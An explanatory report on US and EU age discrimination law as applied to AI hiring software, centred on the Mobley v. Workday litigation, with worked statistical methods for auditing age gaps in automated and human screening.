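The disputed sentence in the Act forbids employers to classify their employees in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". The two courts took "otherwise" to mean that the individual must already be an employee. They also noted that Congress added applicants to the matching sentence of Title VII in 1972, but not to the one in the Act.

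The opposing argument is that "any individual" naturally includes applicants. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court relied on almost the same words in Title VII to strike down requirements for both hiring and transfers. It did so before Congress added applicants to that provision, though the plaintiffs were employees. The narrow reading also has the odd consequence that an employee seeking a transfer could challenge an experience cap, but an outsider applying for the same job could not.

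In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing Mobley v. Workday in federal court in San Francisco, ruled that applicants can bring these claims. Workday had argued that Congress's failed attempts to amend the age law showed that it didn't cover applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument, as the Supreme Court had with similar ones. Workday also relied on Loper Bright, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Lin replied that a 2017 ruling from her own court in favor of applicants had not depended on such deference, and that judges can still find an agency's view persuasive.

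In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing calls most of Workday's arguments "not that great" and sees little news in the ruling. But two appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have accepted Workday's main argument, so the company could well win on it later. Judge Lin's decision doesn't bind other judges. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has not ruled on the question, and in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal to it immediately. She found that an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to an end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

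### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces their biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications.

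| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Mobley sues Workday |
| July 2024 | Judge Lin lets disparate-impact claims proceed but rejects claims of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | She provisionally lets people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group |
| March 2026 | She rules that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law |
| June 2026 | She refuses to dismiss claims under California law |
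| July 2026 | She refuses an immediate appeal on the age ruling |
| September 2026 | The plaintiffs ask her to certify a class action |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks her to break up the age group |
| March 9, 2027 | Hearing on both requests |

The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday tried to exclude people screened by HiredScore's tools from the age claim, but Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Lin refused.

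In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin provisionally certified the age claim as a collective action, which people must choose to join. They can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Members don't have to show that they were qualified, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, though their qualifications could affect any claim for money.

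At that stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that one policy had affected them all, so this order is not a finding that the tools discriminate.

Workday had objected that its AI made no recommendations. Lin answered that a "low" label could count as denying someone a recommendation, and that the plaintiffs' case rested on the AI taking part in decisions, even if it couldn't reject anyone alone. By contrast, she said, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. For the same reason, the group excludes people whom the software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen.

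Under her reasoning, disparate-impact law can apply to an AI score in a combined process even if the software only shows the score to reviewers and doesn't reject anyone itself. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the scores caused older people to lose opportunities.

### Workday's case that recruiters decide

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday filed its opposition to a proposed class action on November 10, 2026. The class action would cover race, sex, age and disability claims and could include millions of applicants. In a second filing that day, Workday asked Judge Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, they would have to pursue their claims individually.

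Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Each customer chooses whether to turn on the features and how to set them up, and the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court could judge its role only one job at a time.

This argument is stronger where reviewers form their own opinions. But a recruiter can make the final decision and still follow the AI, as most people did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment on race. The argument also does little to protect Workday's customers, because if their recruiters made the decisions, an applicant has more reason to sue the employer.

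Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the vast majority of those who joined. The people who gave statements for the plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of those employers used the features, and many people may not belong in the group.

Workday adds that these people reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the tools are harmless, because most applications fail at any employer. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each set of employers.

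No such comparison seems to be available for age. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert therefore didn't analyse age. In 2025 Lin thought graduation year or work experience could often stand in for age when identifying members of the group. The same proxies could help estimate selection rates by age, but only if the plaintiffs can get them for enough applicants.

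Other rulings have made the evidence harder to obtain. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 decision by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She ruled that Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data because it has no right to demand the data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

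Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore keep the results private while telling the public that it tests rigorously to confirm its tools do not harm protected groups. It made that statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

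Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 the judge questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The March hearing could therefore split up the group without deciding whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

### A fair final result may not excuse an unfair stage

An employer might hope that reviewers will offset an age gap in the AI's selections. Suppose the software passes 800 of 2,000 younger applicants and 600 of 2,000 older ones, and reviewers then invite 200 people from each group. The impact ratio is 0.75 at the AI stage but 1 for the whole process.

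In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a case about race, the Supreme Court rejected the defence that a selection process's overall results can excuse a disparate impact at one step. Connecticut required state employees to pass a written test for permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of White ones, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 White ones (14%), so Black candidates did better overall.

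The Court ruled by five votes to four that the final result was no defence. Title VII protects each individual's opportunities, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. The dissenting judges thought disparate impact was about groups, so a process that treated the group well overall should be lawful.

The same reasoning probably applies to age, because the age law also refers to depriving "any individual" of opportunities. In Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works (2017), the Third Circuit relied on Teal in allowing workers aged 50 or over to bring a disparate-impact claim over layoffs, even if better results for workers in their forties hid the gap. Three other appeals courts have refused to recognise such subgroup claims, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Teal can't help outside applicants in states where they can't bring disparate-impact claims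 under the age law.

Teal involved a test that candidates had to pass, and software that removes everyone below a set score works the same way. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a score that reviewers may ignore, because the score alone eliminates no one. An employer can still defend the AI stage as reasonable, however large the gap between age groups.

### Correcting an age gap on purpose

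US federal law lets employers favour older people because of their age. In General Dynamics v. Cline (2004), a company and a union agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for workers already at least 50. Workers in their forties sued, because age discrimination law protects them too. The Supreme Court ruled that the law forbids favouring the young over the old, but not the reverse.

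Race and sex differ from age because Title VII protects everyone, including White people and men. Since 1991 it has also expressly banned adjusting scores or using different pass marks on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but not because of age.

An employer could therefore set a lower pass mark for older applicants without breaking the federal age law. The equalised-odds method that Harris tested, which reverses some decisions according to age group, should also be acceptable. Doing the same for women or Black applicants would probably be illegal if a court treated an AI score as an employment-related test. The law is less clear on methods that change how a model learns but then score everyone by the same rule.

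A process that corrects for age bias can still discriminate among older applicants. In O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that a 56-year-old could have an age claim even though his replacement was 40 and also protected. An employer therefore breaks age discrimination law if it fills the places meant for older applicants with 45-year-olds because they seem younger than the 60-year-olds.

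Some state laws, including Michigan's, also protect younger workers. New York's covers everyone aged 18 or over, and New Jersey's highest court let a bank executive who had lost his job at 25 sue for being considered too young. A lower pass mark for people over 40 could therefore lead to claims by younger applicants in these states.

Employers may also lack the age data they need. Connecticut and Colorado generally forbid them to ask for a date of birth or graduation date on an initial job application. This removes strong age proxies but makes it harder to apply a correction based on each applicant's age.

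The European Union's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 protects people of all ages. In the Kücükdeveci case (2010), the EU's highest court rejected a German rule that ignored work done before the age of 25 when calculating notice periods. Employers can sometimes justify treating age groups differently if they have a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Reversing rejections at random would be hard to defend on that basis. Changing a criterion that unfairly penalises long careers should be safer because the new criterion would apply to everyone.

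### Federal enforcement has retreated

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). Maatman and colleagues report that in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of disparate-impact claims. An Amazon driver sued the EEOC to reopen her sex discrimination case, but a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in November 2025. He ruled that she had no standing to challenge how the agency used its enforcement powers, and suggested that she sue Amazon instead.

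This was a sharp change for the EEOC. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley's claims against Workday.

The executive order didn't change the age discrimination law, and applicants can still sue privately. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but the law lets them sue 60 days later without waiting for an investigation. Losing the EEOC's help is still a large practical loss, because the agency can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, while a rejected applicant usually knows nothing about how other applicants fared.

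The EEOC's views could also affect whether applicants can sue. Lin relied partly on the agency's longstanding position that the age discrimination law covers applicants. If the agency reversed that position, later plaintiffs would lose a useful argument, though the law's wording would stay the same.

### State laws on hiring software

Some states have clarified that their discrimination laws apply to AI. California's regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, require employers to keep related records for four years, and make the quality of any bias testing relevant to a discrimination case.

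California law may also apply outside the state. In June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the law didn't protect people living elsewhere who applied for jobs outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable too. An applicant in Florida who can't use the federal age law might therefore still have a claim against a California vendor.

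Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment and hiring. This could matter especially for older applicants, because Illinois is one of the states where the Kleber ruling blocks their federal disparate-impact claims.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut employers have been unable to use their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so it can apply even when a reviewer makes the final choice. The state's human rights commission may take bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

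Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the old law's main duties took effect. From the end of June 2026, the old law would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Mills attributes the same duty to the new law, but that description closely resembles the old law, so employers should check the new text before relying on Mills.

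### When adding reviewers changes the rules

An employer that adds human review must still comply with discrimination law, but the review can exempt its process from some rules written for automated decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law applies when an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the AI score and the reviewer's score equal weight could fall outside the law.

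The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so even employers that must carry it out don't have to check for age bias. Mills cites a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials had misdirected complaints.

California's privacy regulations make a similar distinction. From January 2027, larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about hiring must notify people and give them information about it. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves the software's list without reading any applications would not qualify.

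European data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation that receives it relies heavily on it. The case concerned loans, but the reasoning could apply to an employer whose recruiters nearly always follow an AI score.

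The EU's AI Act goes further and requires human oversight. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them for hiring tools until December 2, 2027.

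The AI Act requires conditions that make good oversight possible, but it can't ensure that reviewers exercise it well. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, warning people about a discriminatory AI made no measurable difference. An employer could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and let them override any score, and still reject older applicants at a higher rate than younger ones.

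## How can an employer tell whether older applicants are losing out?

To find out, an employer has to know each applicant's age and record both the AI's and the reviewers' decisions on that applicant. Published audits rarely include this information. The largest study of real screening decisions covered race and gender but not age, and a vendor audit that did include age had only 121 people over 40. A study usually needs thousands of older applicants to show that human review narrows an age gap.

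### What to record

For every application, the employer should save the AI's score and recommendation, the reviewer's decision, and whether it overrode the AI. It should also record the job, the pass mark and the software version, because changing any of these can change the result. It should keep records of applicants who drop out too, or a process in which older people give up during a long assessment will look fair. It should store ages in a separate file that reviewers can't open.

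The table shows what these records could reveal about an invented job for which reviewers saw every completed application along with the AI's recommendation.

| Step | Younger | Older | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the application | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.89 |
| AI recommended | 450 of 900 (50%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Reviewers invited, AI recommended | 180 of 450 (40%) | 50 of 168 (30%) | 0.74 |
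| Reviewers invited, AI did not recommend | 45 of 450 (10%) | 14 of 232 (6%) | 0.60 |
| All invitations, of those who completed | 225 of 900 (25%) | 64 of 400 (16%) | 0.64 |
| Whole process | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 64 of 500 (12.8%) | 0.57 |

The AI recommended older applicants at 0.84 times the rate of younger ones, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the reviewers' decisions lowered the ratio to 0.64. The reviewers rejected more of the older applicants the AI had recommended and selected fewer of those it hadn't. An employer that counted overrides without separating them by age would miss this.

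These figures don't prove that the reviewers were biased. The older people the AI passed over might have had lower scores than the younger ones, so it is fairer to compare applicants with similar scores. Even then, the scores may not mean the same thing for both groups. If the AI marks older people down, an older applicant who scores 55 is probably better than a younger one with the same score, and good reviewers would invite more of the older applicants with that score.

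The employer should repeat the calculation for men and women in separate age bands, such as 40 to 49, 50 to 59, and 60 or over. Splitting the 64 older people invited in this example into these six groups leaves an average of only about 11 in each. The employer can get larger groups by combining several months of applications for the same job, but combining different jobs can hide a disparity.

### How pooled figures hid gaps at pymetrics

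*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The study examined race and gender, not age, so it can't show whether the games disadvantage older people, but it does show how an audit can miss a gap between groups.

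For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then determined whether to recommend each applicant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable.

The researchers then checked each position separately. A position failed if a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) failed, and these received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the models for the failing positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, they would have recommended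 about 41,000 more of those applications. Gender gaps were much rarer, with 17 positions failing for women and one for men.

The company had tried to remove bias from every model, so a tool that its vendor has corrected may still treat an employer's applicants unequally. The researchers didn't have the employers' final decisions, so they can't say whether reviewers narrowed or widened the racial gaps.

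Pooling could be even more misleading for age, because older and younger people often apply for different jobs. Suppose an employer uses the same software to screen drivers and analysts.

| Job | Younger selected | Older selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst | 320 of 800 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 204 of 400 (51%) | 1.16 |

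Older applicants for the analyst job are much less likely to pass than younger ones. Older applicants' overall results look better than younger applicants' only because most of them applied for the other job, which has a higher pass rate.

To check whether luck could explain a gap in one job, the employer can use the same test as Bommasani and colleagues:

z = (younger group's rate − older group's rate) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/number of younger + 1/number of older)]

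Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If there were no real difference between the groups, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the analysts, z is 3.1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

An employer that tests 100 jobs will get some false alarms. In the pymetrics data, 136 positions failed for Black applicants before the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and 82 failed afterwards. The other 54 are still worth checking, because a regulator might investigate one of them on its own.

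Some jobs attract too few older applicants to test separately. For these, the employer can work out how many more older applicants would have passed at the younger group's rate, then add up these shortfalls across jobs. Among analysts, 24 older applicants passed but 40 would have at that rate, a shortfall of 16. Shortfalls of two or three people in each of 20 such jobs could be good evidence of a problem, although no single job would show it.

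A vendor's audit may not go into this detail. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's example of how to audit a hiring tool appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

### When applicants' ages are missing

Many employers can't do any of these calculations because they don't know their applicants' ages. Payroll records don't solve the problem, since they cover only the people who were hired.

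The simplest solution is to ask applicants their age and let them decline, as many will. In the pymetrics data, gender was missing for 52% of applicants and race for 60%, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. Missing answers can badly distort the ratio if they are related to who succeeds, but otherwise they do little harm.

An employer can miss a disparity if older applicants who fail are less likely to give their age than those who pass. Suppose 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones pass, a ratio of 0.67. Half of the younger applicants give their age, whatever their result, so their measured pass rate stays at 30%. Among 400 older applicants, 60 of the 80 who passed give their age, but only 120 of the 320 who failed do. The older group's measured pass rate is then 60 out of 180, or 33%, and the ratio appears to be 1.11. Asking everyone their age before they know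 the result should reduce this error. The company pymetrics asked on a screen at the end of its assessment.

Applicants may be more willing to give their age if an outside organisation holds the data. It could store birth dates under anonymous ID numbers, match them to the AI's scores and the reviewers' decisions, and give the employer only the totals. In a similar arrangement, pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues scores and demographic data with anonymised IDs, and their agreement barred them from identifying anyone. This protects privacy, but it can't supply the ages of people who refuse to give them. Records that fail to match also leave new gaps, and totals for a very small group can still identify someone.

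The employer can also estimate age from graduation year, usually by assuming that people graduate at about 22. This needs no cooperation from applicants, but it makes anyone who studied late look too young. A woman who graduated in 2010 at 35 is now 51, but the estimate would be 38. The method also fails for people without degrees and for those who leave the date off, which older applicants have the most reason to do.

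Mistakes in estimating applicants' ages usually make a gap in pass rates look smaller. Suppose 30% of 1,000 younger applicants and 22.5% of 200 older ones pass, so the older group's pass rate is 0.75 times the younger group's. If the estimates misclassify 5% of each group, the "older" group contains 190 older people and 50 younger ones, and the ratio rises to just over 0.80. The employer would think it had met the four-fifths rule. There seems to be no published figure for how often estimates from graduation year are wrong, so an employer should check by asking a random sample of applicants for their birth dates.

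The estimate does have one advantage if the software reacts to the graduation year, because the estimated age is then closer than the real age to the information the software used. The woman who graduated at 35 may be treated like a 38-year-old. But the law protects her because she is 51, so the employer still needs to know how people of her real age fare.

An employer can test the software itself without knowing any applicant's age. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models write a CV that met a real job's requirements, then made better and worse versions by adding or removing qualifications. They also made equally qualified versions that differed only in signs of race or gender. A good screening tool should pick the better CV from an unequal pair and show no preference between equal ones. The unequal pairs also expose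 a tool that treats groups equally only because it chooses almost at random.

Castleman and colleagues didn't test age, but an employer could do so by changing the graduation year in the same way. The employer would face the usual problem of deciding what experience to give the older applicant, and the test wouldn't measure how the human reviewers treat older applicants.

### What 121 older people can show

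Eightfold AI, a recruitment software company, sells an AI interviewer that questions applicants aloud. A language model scores the transcript, and hiring managers see only the overall score. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers this tool. New York City's law requires audits only for race and gender, but Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports that the company also assessed age.

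| Inferred age | People interviewed | Share scoring at or above the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 40 | 121 | 0.802 |
| Under 40 | 2,759 | 0.723 |

Older people did better, with an impact ratio of 1.11. The difference is 7.9 percentage points, with a standard error (how much it would vary by luck) of about 3.7 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. The test that Bommasani and colleagues used calculates the standard error slightly differently and gives a z-score with an absolute value of 1.9, which just misses statistical significance. If one fewer older person had reached the median, the difference wouldn't have been significant by either method.

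Provided that the ages are right, the audit is still fairly good evidence that the AI didn't heavily favour younger people overall. If it had, with a true ratio of 0.80 for example, older people would almost certainly not have come out ahead in a sample of this size.

Some of the 121 people in the older group may not be older. Eightfold inferred an age for all 2,880 people, and BABL AI doesn't explain how in its published report. Because the older group is so small, even a low error rate matters. If the method wrongly put 2% of the younger people in the older group, they would make up about 55 of the 121.

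The audit also can't show whether older people do well in each job or age band. If 30 of the 121 were over 55, the share of them who did well would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The ratio may also depend on the pass mark. About 73% of the people interviewed scored at or above the median, because many tied at the median. The city's rule, which BABL AI quotes, counts only scores above the median, so it would exclude everyone who tied, and the ratio might be quite different. Many employers are also far more selective. If an employer invited only the top 10% and age made no difference, about 12 of the older people would get through, and luck alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.5.

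BABL AI's criteria call for an analysis of uncertainty, but the published tables have no margins of error. This omission is common. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring software and found that researchers reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time.

Eightfold's AI interviewer passed BABL AI's audit, but the result doesn't cover age because the audit did not assess whether testing was sufficient for groups other than race and gender. Eightfold ran the tests itself, using default questions and scoring criteria that its customers can change.

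Finally, the figures cover only people who had an interview, and just 4% of them were over 40. Few older people may have applied, or many may have applied and been removed by the employers' earlier screening. If the 121 older interviewees came from 400 applicants and the 2,759 younger ones from 5,518, then 30% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones reached the interview, a ratio of 0.61. The older interviewees' better scores would raise the overall ratio only to 0.67.

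An employer would need the same figures for whatever tool it uses before the interview. Eightfold also sells a Matching Model. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) describes that model's audit as covering gender and race or ethnicity.

### Testing whether human review helps

An employer should also calculate the impact ratio for the process it replaced. A new ratio of 0.70 is too low, but it is an improvement if the old one was 0.60. However, the new process may not have caused the improvement. The employer might have advertised different jobs that year, or attracted older applicants with better qualifications.

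A randomised test avoids this problem. For each job, the employer would randomly assign applicants to one of three processes: AI alone, reviewers alone, or reviewers who can see the AI's recommendation. Comparing the third with the first shows what human review adds to the AI, and comparing it with the second shows what the AI adds to human review.

Each process should invite the same share of its applicants, because inviting a larger share tends to raise the ratio by itself. The employer should also assign reviewers at random and keep each one in a single process, so that reviewers used to the AI's advice don't judge applicants in the reviewers-only group. Interviewers who don't know which process picked each applicant can then rate the people invited, to check that a smaller age gap hasn't come from careless selection.

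Rejecting real applicants by AI alone could be unfair and, in Europe, unlawful. The employer can avoid this by recording the AI's provisional decision on every applicant before the reviewers decide. Each applicant then has two results, one from the AI alone and one from the combined process. This comparison works only for selection. To find out whether a process makes older people drop out, the employer still has to put different applicants through different processes.

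### How many applicants the test needs

Suppose the employer wants to know whether human review raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. The number of older applicants needed in each process, with an equal number of younger ones, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ (ln 0.80 − ln 0.70)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. V measures how much luck affects the results. The employer calculates (1 − s) ÷ s for each age group's selection rate, s, in each of the two processes, then adds the four answers to get V.

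If both processes invite 30% of younger applicants, a rise in the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 means inviting 24% of older applicants instead of 21%. V is then 2.33 + 2.33 + 3.76 + 3.17 = 11.6, and n is about 5,100. The table shows how n changes with how selective the employer is.

| Younger applicants invited | Older applicants invited | Older applicants needed per process | Total applicants, three processes |
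| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 35% → 40% | 2,400 | 14,000 |
| 30% | 21% → 24% | 5,100 | 31,000 |
| 10% | 7% → 8% | 18,800 | 113,000 |

If only one applicant in five is over 40, the total in the middle row rises to about 53,000. The positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications, so a typical position would have far too few.

If the employer records the AI's provisional decision on every applicant, it can compare that decision with the final one for the same people, so the test needs far fewer applicants. If the reviewers invite 70% of the AI's choices in each age group, about 4,500 applicants are enough at the 30% rate, half of them older. Comparing AI alone with the combined process in separate groups of applicants would take about 20,400.

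These estimates treat every decision as independent, which isn't quite true when one reviewer makes hundreds of them. If three people do all the reviewing, the test mostly measures those three, however many applications they read. Smaller employers that use the same software could run the test together to get more reviewers and more older applicants, as long as they compared people applying for the same job.
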